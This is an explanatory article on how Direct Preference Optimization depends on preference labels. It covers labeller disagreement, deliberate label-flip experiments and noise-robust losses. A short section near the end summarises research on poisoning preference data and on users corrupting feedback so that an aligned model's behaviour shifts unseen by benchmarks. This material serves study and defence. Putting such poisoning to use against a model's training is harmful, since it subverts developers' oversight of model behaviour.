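# How DPO depends on its preference data and on the reward models that label it

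## What DPO learns from a preference pair, and who labels the pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two responses to it, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers usually apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given responses, and they use it largely for qualities such as tone and helpfulness that nobody can write down as a formula.

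*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO as a simpler way to train a language model on comparisons between responses. The established method was to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives a response a numerical score, and then train the language model against those scores by reinforcement learning. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning, but it still needs a labeller to decide which response is better. The labeller can be a person, but in many pipelines developers still use a reward model to label the data.

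### The older two-stage method

The two-stage method starts from an SFT model, which answers each prompt twice. People mark the better answer. The reward model r(x, y), which scores response y to prompt x, must then account for those marks, and that takes a formula for turning scores into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

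σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability that one response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

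In the second stage the language model, now called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, adjusts the policy so that the scores rise. Left to itself the policy would wander into text unlike anything the reward model learned from, where its scores mean little. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model:

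maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π₀ is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

### How DPO removes the reward model

This objective has an exact solution. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, goes through the algebra line by line, but the idea is short. Dividing by β and merging the reward with the reference probability turns the whole objective into a KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy for a reward r is therefore that distribution:

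πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula scales each response's probability under the reference model up if its reward is high and down if it is low. Z(x) is the normaliser that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

Rafailov and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

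r(x, y) = β · log(πᵣ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

A reward is thus a log ratio between two language models, apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is easy to compute, because it needs only the probabilities that two models assign to two given texts. With y₊ for the chosen response and y₋ for the rejected one, the margin of a pair is

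m = β · log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − β · log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))

and the DPO loss is −log σ(m), averaged over all pairs. This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the policy standing where the reward model stood. The quantity β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) is the policy's implicit reward for a response. Because the prompt's own term has dropped out, the implicit reward can rank two responses to one prompt, but it gives no basis for comparing answers to different prompts.

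The gradient of the loss shows what a single pair does to the policy:

gradient = −β · σ(−m) · (∇log π(y₊|x) − ∇log π(y₋|x))

Training moves against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, and shrinks as the policy's ranking comes to match the label. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, training without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

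### One pair in numbers

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are 0, the margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has raised the chosen response's log ratio to 2 and lowered the rejected response's to −1. The policy now gives the chosen response about seven times its original probability and the rejected one a little over a third. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.554, and the weight is σ(−0.3) = 0.426, which is still 85% of its initial value. At this β, the two log ratios would have to differ by about 30 before the weight fell below 0.05.

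Log ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3. The loss falls as the gap widens, even when the chosen response becomes less probable. According to Lambert, both probabilities often fall in practice, the rejected one further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that are not in the data.

The DPO loss does not depend on how much better the chosen response is. A pair with an excellent answer and a useless one supplies one bit, and so does a pair of nearly identical good answers. The weight reflects the policy's current probabilities, not the labeller's confidence. If the label is reversed, the same pair pushes the policy the opposite way, with a larger weight of 0.574.

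### Prompts, responses and labels

A preference dataset can have bad prompts, bad responses or bad labels. The prompts may be trivial, or unlike anything users ask. The responses may both be poor, too similar for the policy to learn anything from, or written in a style far from the policy's own. The labels may favour the worse response. Relabelling fixes a wrong label but doesn't help when both responses are bad. Lambert stresses that "chosen" means only "better than the alternative shown", so a response to a maths problem may be labelled "chosen" even when both responses are wrong.

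*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates roughly how much improving each of the three parts helps. The study trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO each time, improved the data one part at a time, and measured the average score over six benchmarks. Better labelling added 1.78 points, better prompt selection 1.07, and better pairing of responses 2.46. Each gain depends on the changes made before it, and the starting dataset was already reasonable, so these figures don't measure how much damage a bad part can do. Still, the largest gain came from the choice of responses, which suggests that data quality depends on more than correct labels.

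In the original DPO recipe, one samples both responses from the reference model, has people label them, and trains on the result, so every pair consists of text the policy might produce. Rafailov and colleagues noted that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, and their own experiments departed from the recipe. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used human labels that another team had collected on a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unidentified language model. They had no matching SFT model for this dataset, so they first fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the data. Only the third experiment, on film reviews, used pairs from their own SFT model, and a sentiment classifier labelled those.

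### The four kinds of labeller

DPO was designed for human labellers, but they are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI judge.

An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare or score responses. AI judges now label most of the popular DPO datasets. A reward model also scores responses, but it learned to do so from earlier preference labels, so it passes on whatever those labels contained. The remaining kind of labeller is a rule, which works where a program can check the response. A rule is reliable for the property it checks but doesn't measure anything else about the response. In mathematics, the chosen response can be one with the right final answer and the rejected response one with a wrong answer. For instructions such as "start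 each sentence with the letter g", a developer can prompt a model once with the constraint and once without it, then use the response that obeys the constraint as the chosen one.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Human errors vary in direction, so they partly average out over a large dataset. An AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and a policy can learn a repeated mistake as if it were a preference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) provides early evidence of such biases. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. With the default prompt, it also misgraded 14 of 20 maths questions, including some it could solve when asked directly. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first wrote its own solution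 and was then given that solution as a reference.

The best-known dataset with AI labels is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It has 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the scores consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 all four responses at once, along with a written description of each grade, and required it to explain its scores. A common way to turn such scores into preference pairs is to take the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected.

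Cui and colleagues used the scores to train a reward model and then a policy with PPO. Other developers made UltraFeedback a standard source of data for DPO. Training on it differs from the original DPO recipe in two ways, because models other than the one being trained wrote the responses and no person labelled them.

### How often labellers disagree

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected published disagreement rates for three kinds of labeller in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Their figure for people is 19 to 37%, which they attribute to crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The rates are 15% to just over 41% for AI judges, depending on the dataset, and 21 to 37% for reward models.

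Both ends of the range for human disagreement come from the same set of votes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* collected them from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered experts. Two people disagreed in 19% of comparisons when both had picked a side, and in 37% when ties counted as a possible verdict. The range therefore shows how much the treatment of ties can change the disagreement rate, not a difference between careful and careless labellers.

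More recent studies still find disagreement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples, and GPT-5-Thinking matched their majority preference 75.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it 73.9% of the time, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking and only 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raw percentages can overstate how well a judge performs when one verdict is much more common than the other.

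| Who is compared | Material | Disagreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | MT-Bench, ties left out | 19% | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
| Two people | MT-Bench, ties counted | 37% | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
| GPT-4 and a person | MT-Bench, ties left out | 15% | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
| GPT-4 and a person | MT-Bench, ties counted | 34% | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
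| Two people | 400 pairs of chat responses, ties counted | 42–45% | Cui and colleagues |
| GPT-4 and a person | The same 400 pairs, ties counted | 40% | Cui and colleagues |
| Reward model and human labels | Four public datasets | 26–35% | Cui and colleagues |
| Two people | Reddit summaries of similar quality | 35% | Rafailov and colleagues |
| Two people | Reddit summaries, one usually much worse | 13% | Rafailov and colleagues |
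| GPT-5-Thinking and a majority of three experts | 100 samples | 25% | *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* |

On the same material, GPT-4 disagreed with a person slightly less often than two people disagreed with each other. Cui and colleagues also compared each labeller with the majority vote of their three student annotators. GPT-4 matched the majority in 68.6% of cases, while the individual students matched it in 60 to 63%. This is a respectable result for a judge, but it shows only that GPT-4's judgments are close to typical human opinion.

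### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Label noise has to be defined against a standard, and studies choose different ones. Gao and colleagues define a noisy label as one that differs from the ground truth, such as a domain expert's preference. Most reported rates instead measure how often two labellers disagree, without establishing that either is right.

Labellers can disagree for several reasons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides the problems of preference data into heterogeneity, distinguishability and noise. People may want different things from an answer (heterogeneity), or the two responses may be so close that either label is defensible (distinguishability). Only noise, in the narrow sense, means that a label is wrong. The MT-Bench study gives some idea of the proportions. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the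 researchers showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%.

Close calls probably account for much of the rest. The Reddit summaries in the table suggest this, as does newer work. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while another picked a side. When two people both picked a side, they agreed well. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every item and were unanimous on only about a quarter of them. How often an AI judge agreed with the winning human label closely tracked how much the people agreed with each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models' scores also track human ratings less well when annotators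 disagree or when the responses are of similar quality.

Judges do make real errors, and a study can sometimes identify them. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 and their students disagreed on coding, maths and logic questions. An expert then worked out the correct answers, and the resulting tally closely matched the students' verdicts, so GPT-4 was at fault on those questions.

A disagreement rate alone does not show how much of the disagreement is error. If every pair has one right label and two people make independent mistakes at the same rate, a disagreement rate of 19% means that each is wrong about 11% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, labellers can disagree without either making an error. If one response leads by a reward of 2, each labeller prefers it with a probability of 88%, so two labellers will disagree on 21% of such pairs even when both behave as the model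 predicts. Agreement does not prove that labels are correct either. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) built preference pairs from the separate annotations of four AI judges. The direction stayed the same for 91.7% of pairs and reversed for only 1.2%. Labels this stable contain little random noise, but four judges with a common bias would produce the same figures.

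DPO can't distinguish these cases, because a dataset normally keeps only one label per pair. A pair that split ten people six to four looks the same in the data as one on which they all agreed. Unless similar pairs elsewhere carry the opposite label, the policy learns from both as if the chosen response were clearly better.

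## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

Nobody knows exactly how many labels in an ordinary preference dataset are wrong, so researchers who want to measure how much wrong labels harm DPO introduce errors on purpose. They take labels they are willing to treat as correct, flip a known share, and train with DPO on the result. Much of what they find follows from the DPO loss.

### What one reversed label does

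In the worked example above, the pair had a margin of 0.3, and reversing its label raised the gradient weight from 0.426 to 0.574. The difference grows as the policy learns. At a margin of 3, the correct label has a weight of 0.047 and the reversed label has a weight of 0.953. A wrong label therefore has the largest effect on pairs that the policy already orders correctly, and at this margin it would take about 20 correct labels on similar pairs to cancel one wrong label.

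Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that, for a simplified class of policies, flipping a pair's label shifts its gradient by a constant amount throughout training. This is because the gradient weights for the two possible labels always add up to 1. Late in training, the correct label would have contributed almost nothing to the gradient, so nearly all of the shift is harm from the wrong label.

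When some preference labels are wrong, the pairs that DPO weights most heavily are often the mislabelled ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that this makes DPO prone to overfitting those pairs.

### Random flips with unlimited data

Suppose that every label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the pair. Let P be the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B before any flips. After the flips, the labels favour A with probability (1 − η)P + η(1 − P). DPO fits the frequencies in its data, so this becomes its new target. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, state the result as a theorem:

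P′ = P + (1 − 2P)η

With P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the target falls to 0.74. At η = 0.4 it is 0.58, and at η = 0.5 every preference becomes 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives P′ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(P − ½), so random flips shrink every preference towards indifference by the same factor and don't reverse any preference as long as η is below one half.

Wang and colleagues checked this on a single pair whose label they drew repeatedly. With an ordinary loss, the learned preference settled near 0.8 when 20% of the labels were wrong and near 0.6 when 40% were. It stops in the first case because, at 0.8, each correct label has a gradient weight of 0.2 and each wrong label a weight of 0.8, so four correct labels exactly balance one wrong one.

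Shrinking the preference from 0.9 to 0.74 cuts the margin from 2.2 to about 1.05, so the policy ends up nearer to the reference model than it should. It still ranks the responses correctly but writes the better kind less often than it would have with clean labels.

### Why finite data makes it worse

The formula holds only with enough labels for the errors to average out. A flip rate of η shrinks the signal by a factor of 1 − 2η, while sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of pairs. To keep the same precision, the dataset must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which means 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) derives at least this rate of growth for data in which good and bad examples are hard to tell apart.

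Overfitting adds to the problem because each pair usually has only one label, which a large model can memorise. If that label is wrong, the policy can always lower its loss on the pair by making the worse response even more probable relative to the better one. The mixture of labels in Wang and colleagues' test stopped this at a moderate preference, but a single label sets no such limit.

Liang and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries fit this account. When they reversed 20% of the labels, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 49.0% to 53.6% with a second pass when they added no flips, but with 20% flips it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three. The distributions of DPO loss on correct and reversed pairs were similar from the start and drew closer with more training, as one would expect if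 the policy was learning the wrong labels along with the right ones.

### Measuring the whole curve, from 0 to 50%

Gao and colleagues, whose collected disagreement rates appeared earlier, made an early and unusually complete set of measurements at Google. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth, calling it the gold reward model. The policy was a smaller T5 model, with 770 million parameters. After SFT, it generated eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. The gold model's scores determined the correct label for each pair and, after DPO, how often the trained policy's responses beat the SFT model's.

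Because the gold model defines both the correct label and the winner, no label is wrong at a flip rate of 0%. This can't be guaranteed when people label the data. But the win rates measure success with the gold model, which is not quite the same as success with people.

Gao and colleagues tested two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in dialogues, and introduced label errors in three ways. Random noise flipped every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise drew each label with a probability that depended on the gap between the two gold scores, so most errors fell on pairs with close scores. Gaussian noise added a random error to each gold score before the two were compared, to imitate an inaccurate reward model. For each type, they tested flip rates up to 50%, with five to ten runs per setting.

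Raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy still beat the SFT model on more than half of the prompts. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the win rate fell below one half, so training made the policy worse than the SFT model.

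The paper's abstract gives only the figure for the steep part of the curve, where a ten-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Later work, including the introduction to Liang and colleagues' paper, has repeated this figure without the range to which it applies. It is right for data that are already close to useless, but a developer who reduces errors from 20% to 10% should expect the win rate to rise by less than ten points on these tasks. Most published disagreement rates lie between 15% and 41%, and not all disagreement is error, so many real datasets are probably on the flatter part of the curve.

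The three types of noise did about equal harm at the same flip rate, with no significant differences between them. This is a little surprising, since an error on a close pair should matter less than an error on a clear one.

### Regularisation and filtering

Gao and colleagues then tried to limit the damage with stronger regularisation, but it did not help. Raising β, which holds the policy closer to the reference model, brought no general benefit and sometimes made the results worse on the Reddit task. Raising the dropout rate, the share of activations switched off at random during training, clearly lowered the win rate. Both measures restrain learning from correct labels as much as from wrong ones.

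Filtering worked better for two of the three noise types. The researchers used the gold scores to compute the Bradley-Terry model's confidence in each pair, and dropped pairs below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4, they removed more than half of the data without replacing it. Performance still improved consistently under stochastic and Gaussian noise, at every flip rate and on both tasks. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance everywhere.

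The same filter did not help with uniformly random noise. Stochastic and Gaussian errors are concentrated among close pairs, so discarding those pairs lowers the share of wrong labels in the remaining data. Uniformly random errors are as common among clear pairs as among close ones, so filtering left the researchers with fewer pairs and the same noise rate at every threshold they tried.

The filter evidently used the size of the gold model's score gap but not its direction, since comparing directions would have exposed every reversed label. It still needed scores from the model that defines the correct labels in this experiment. A developer has only an approximate reward model, which may be confident about pairs it gets wrong.

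### Results on larger models

T5-Large is a small model by current standards, and Gao and colleagues left open whether their findings would hold for other models. Three later studies flipped labels uniformly at random and reported how ordinary DPO performed as flips increased, using it as a baseline for their own modified losses. These studies are by Liang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*).

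Win rate of ordinary DPO (%), by share of labels reversed:

| Policy | Data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6 | – | 86.2 | – | 82.7 | Liang and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | – | 68.3 | – | 65.8 | Liang and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | Reddit summaries | 63.0 | – | 56.8 | – | 49.6 | Liang and colleagues |
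| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5 | – | 56.2 | – | 54.0 | Liang and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | – | 46.1 | – | 44.7 | Liang and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | Reddit summaries | 56.8 | – | 42.4 | – | 35.2 | Liang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Anthropic dialogues | 85.4 | – | 80.4 | – | 69.8 | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reddit summaries | 72.2 | – | 64.6 | – | 56.1 | Wang and colleagues |
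| Qwen-3-1.7B | Anthropic dialogues | 75.4 | – | 68.2 | – | 58.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | Reddit summaries | 73.9 | – | 65.4 | – | 54.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | UltraFeedback | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – | Luo and colleagues |

Results can be compared only within a row, because the opponents and judges differ between rows. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each policy with its own SFT model. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare theirs with an older OpenAI model or, for the summaries, with the chosen responses in the dataset. Luo and colleagues used a reward model to compare theirs with the same model trained by DPO on unflipped labels, so their row starts at 50%.

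Scores fall at every step in every row. The steepest falls are about seven points for each ten points of added flips, far less than 30. The decline speeds up as flips increase in Wang and colleagues' four rows and in Luo and colleagues' row, as it did for T5, but Llama-2-7B lost more from the first 20% of flips than from the second.

These figures somewhat understate the harm from each wrong label, because some of the original labels were already wrong. If a quarter of them were, reversing 20% of all labels at random would correct some errors and create others, raising the error rate only from 25% to 35%. Reversing 40% would raise it to 45%. On that assumption, Llama-3.2-3B on the Anthropic dialogues lost 5 points between 25% and 35%, then nearly 11 between 35% and 45%. This decline is steeper than the table shows, though still gentler than T5's above 40%.

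### What decides how much noise a model can take

Im and Li offer the best explanation so far for the bend in the curve. They ask how often a model ranks unseen pairs correctly after a limited number of training steps, which is closer to practice than the usual analysis of fully converged training. Their theory covers DPO and several related losses. In it, each response is a single token, and the prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation. One token is the right answer for the first cluster and the other token is right for the second. With N pairs, and with γ measuring how tightly each cluster holds together, the error rate stays close to zero as long as

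η ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

where O(·) stands for a quantity of that order. More data or tighter clusters bring the tolerable flip rate closer to one half. The guarantee also requires the clusters to lie far enough apart. Close to η = ½, the expected error rate climbs in a nearly straight line towards 50%, which is pure guessing.

Every accuracy curve must reach 50% when half the labels are wrong, so a curve that stays flat for longer must fall more steeply at the end. A sharp drop once more than 40% of the labels are wrong may therefore be partly a sign that the data were easy to learn from.

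To test the theory on a real model, Im and Li fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters on statements that do or do not fit a given behaviour, with flip rates from 0 to 50% and ten runs each. The average representations of fitting and unfitting statements were 18.3 apart for one behaviour, "willingness to make acausal trades", and only 5.1 apart for the other, "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy began to decline linearly at a lower flip rate for the less separated behaviour.

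Separation also depends on the model. For the safety behaviour, it was 3.3 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the least robust of the three models, and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the most robust. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training as an easy way to gauge how much label noise will matter.

Im and Li measure ranking accuracy on short, clear-cut items, and that measure can't simply replace a win rate on free text. Accuracy depends only on which response the policy ranks higher, and random flips can weaken the preference without changing that order, as the formula for P′ shows. This would help explain why Gao and colleagues' win rates start to fall at low flip rates, where Im and Li's accuracy on well-separated data barely changes.

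### Random errors and systematic errors

All of the reassuring results so far concern errors that do not favour any particular kind of response, but real labellers also make errors that do. Suppose an AI judge favours long answers. Among 100 pairs, the worse response is the longer one in 30, and the judge mislabels 20 of those 30 and none of the other 70. The overall flip rate of 20% looks harmless, but the rate among those 30 pairs is 67%, and the formula turns a true preference of 0.9 into 0.37. The policy learns to prefer the worse response on such pairs, and more labels from the same judge will not correct it.

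Luo and colleagues study this difference in a model where preferences are a weighted sum of features, so the true preference can be written as a vector of weights. They argue that when the features are symmetrically distributed, random flips shorten the vector that DPO learns but do not change its direction. Flips that depend on the features can change its direction, even when they affect a minority of pairs.

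In their simulations, the direction learned from correct labels was about 9° from the true one. With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, the average error was 22°, which reflects the limited number of comparisons (2,000 or 8,000) and not a consistent pull to one side. The researchers then made flips more likely on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features had a skewed distribution, the error was 16° at a flip rate of 10%, 24° at 20%, 37° at 30% and 58° at 40%. With a symmetric distribution, these flips did no more damage to the direction than random ones, so a systematic error does not always mislead the policy.

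This limits two of the earlier findings. Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters and its type does not, but none of their three types favoured any feature of the responses. Even when they imitated an inaccurate reward model, they drew its errors at random, whereas a real reward model repeats its errors on similar responses. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold for errors with unequal probabilities if one uses the average flip rate. That can't be true in general, because an average of 30% could mean 60% in one cluster and none in the other, which would make most labels in the first cluster wrong.

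Experiments that flip labels at random therefore describe careless labelling better than biased labelling. By Lambert's rule of thumb, they are then a better guide to human labels than to AI labels. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) question whether even human labels are all equally likely to flip, and let the probability of a flip depend on the pair.

### Deliberately corrupted labels

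An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour can choose which labels to corrupt, so the overall flip rate is a poor measure of the danger. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that, for some aims, corrupting a small share of the preference data is enough to affect a model trained with DPO, and that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO to such corruption. Other aims required far more corrupted data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) gives a theoretical comparison of DPO and training with a separate reward model.

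Yang and colleagues propose a defence that removes or down-weights the pairs whose reversal could do the most harm, without trying to identify which labels are corrupt. This limits the possible damage but also throws away correct labels, so the policy differs from one trained on clean data even when nobody has tampered with the labels.

Ordinary users can also corrupt training data when a developer trains on their feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found effects of similar size with DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from ratings of single responses. The models' scores on a short test of general knowledge did not change significantly, so a routine benchmark check would not have revealed the problem.

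## Loss functions that correct for wrong labels

Stronger regularisation did not protect DPO from wrong labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because it also restrains learning from correct labels. Other researchers have changed the loss to allow for wrong labels. The two best-known versions, conservative DPO and robust DPO, both assume every label is equally likely to be wrong, but they change the gradient in opposite directions.

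### Two losses for a known flip rate

Suppose a developer assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the pair. Let A be the ordinary DPO loss on the pair as labelled, −log σ(m), and let B be the loss with the label reversed, −log σ(−m). Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023 to mix the two:

conservative DPO: (1 − ε) · A + ε · B

This is label smoothing. At ε = 0.2 the policy trains as if 80% of labellers had chosen one response and 20% the other. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

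robust DPO (rDPO): ((1 − ε) · A − ε · B) / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the effect of flipped labels on average. If the correct label for a pair gives the loss A, then with probability 1 − ε the observed label is correct and the rDPO loss is the one above. With probability ε the label is reversed, A and B swap places, and the loss is ((1 − ε) · B − ε · A) / (1 − 2ε). When the two cases are weighted by their probabilities and added, the B terms cancel, leaving ((1 − ε)² − ε²) · A / (1 − 2ε). This equals A, because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. The expected rDPO loss on noisy labels is therefore the DPO loss on correct labels, so rDPO is unbiased, provided that ε is below one half and equals the true flip rate.

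Both methods shift DPO's gradient weight by a constant. Conservative DPO subtracts ε and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). The earlier example pair had a margin of 0.3 and a DPO weight of 0.426. At ε = 0.2, its weight is 0.226 under conservative DPO and 0.759 under rDPO.

rDPO pushes harder when labels are less trustworthy, even on pairs whose labels are wrong. If the label of that pair is reversed, its weight is 0.574 under DPO and 0.908 under rDPO. But when four in five labels are correct, the average push in the right direction is 0.8 × 0.759 − 0.2 × 0.908 = 0.426, exactly what DPO would give with clean labels. With the same noisy labels, the average is only 0.226 under ordinary DPO and 0.106 under conservative DPO.

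Conservative DPO therefore makes the bias worse. Random flips have already moved every preference closer to 0.5, and smoothing moves it closer again by the same factor. If the true preference is 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, then with unlimited data DPO learns a preference of 0.74, conservative DPO learns 0.64, and rDPO learns 0.9.

The argument for conservative DPO applies when data is limited and the policy can memorise the single label on each pair. Conservative DPO's gradient weight reaches zero when the policy gives the label a probability of 1 − ε, which at ε = 0.2 means a margin of 1.39. Beyond that point, the gradient reduces the margin. Under rDPO, the weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third at ε = 0.2. Like DPO, rDPO therefore sets no limit on how far a single wrong label can push the policy. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theorems by assuming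 that the policy's parameters stay within fixed bounds.

### What the guarantee covers

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average reward of the rDPO policy falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount of the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The first factor is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. Keeping the error constant therefore takes about 2.8 or 25 times as much data, the same multiples that sampling error alone required. rDPO removes the bias that random flips cause, but it can't restore the information they destroy.

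The result holds for log-linear policies, which correspond to training only the last layer of a language model. It also requires the SFT model's responses to vary enough in every feature the policy has to learn about. For a full neural network, the bound has an extra term that does not vanish as the data grow.

The developer must also choose the right ε, and overestimating the flip rate is riskier than underestimating it. If the labels favour response A with probability P′, rDPO learns the preference (P′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Suppose the true preference is 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, so P′ is 0.74. A developer who assumes 10% flips gets 0.8, which is still an improvement on DPO. One who assumes 30% gets 1.1, which is not a probability, so no finite margin minimises the loss and training keeps widening the margin between the two responses.

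A correct overall error rate also does not help with systematic errors. Where the AI judge that favoured long answers led DPO to learn a preference of 0.37 instead of 0.9, rDPO with ε set to the judge's overall error rate of 0.2 would learn 0.28, because it moves every preference away from 0.5, including those that already point the wrong way.

### How the two losses perform

Chowdhury and colleagues ran their main test on film reviews. A GPT-2 Large model, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, continued the first 20 tokens of each review in four ways. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and its scores determined the correct labels. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, reversed 40% of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs, and trained for 1,000 steps. They also applied both corrections to the loss of a separate reward model and trained a policy against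 it with PPO.

Mean reward, with 1 as the maximum:

| Training labels and correction | DPO | PPO with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, no correction | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% reversed, no correction | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% reversed, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% reversed, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The policy trained with rDPO did as well as one trained on clean labels. Smoothing hurt DPO but helped the reward model. Using a separate reward model did not by itself protect against wrong labels, since PPO without a correction scored lower than DPO. The spread of the scores suggests that most reviews were either clearly positive or clearly negative. If so, a mean of 0.88 implies that about one review in eight was negative.

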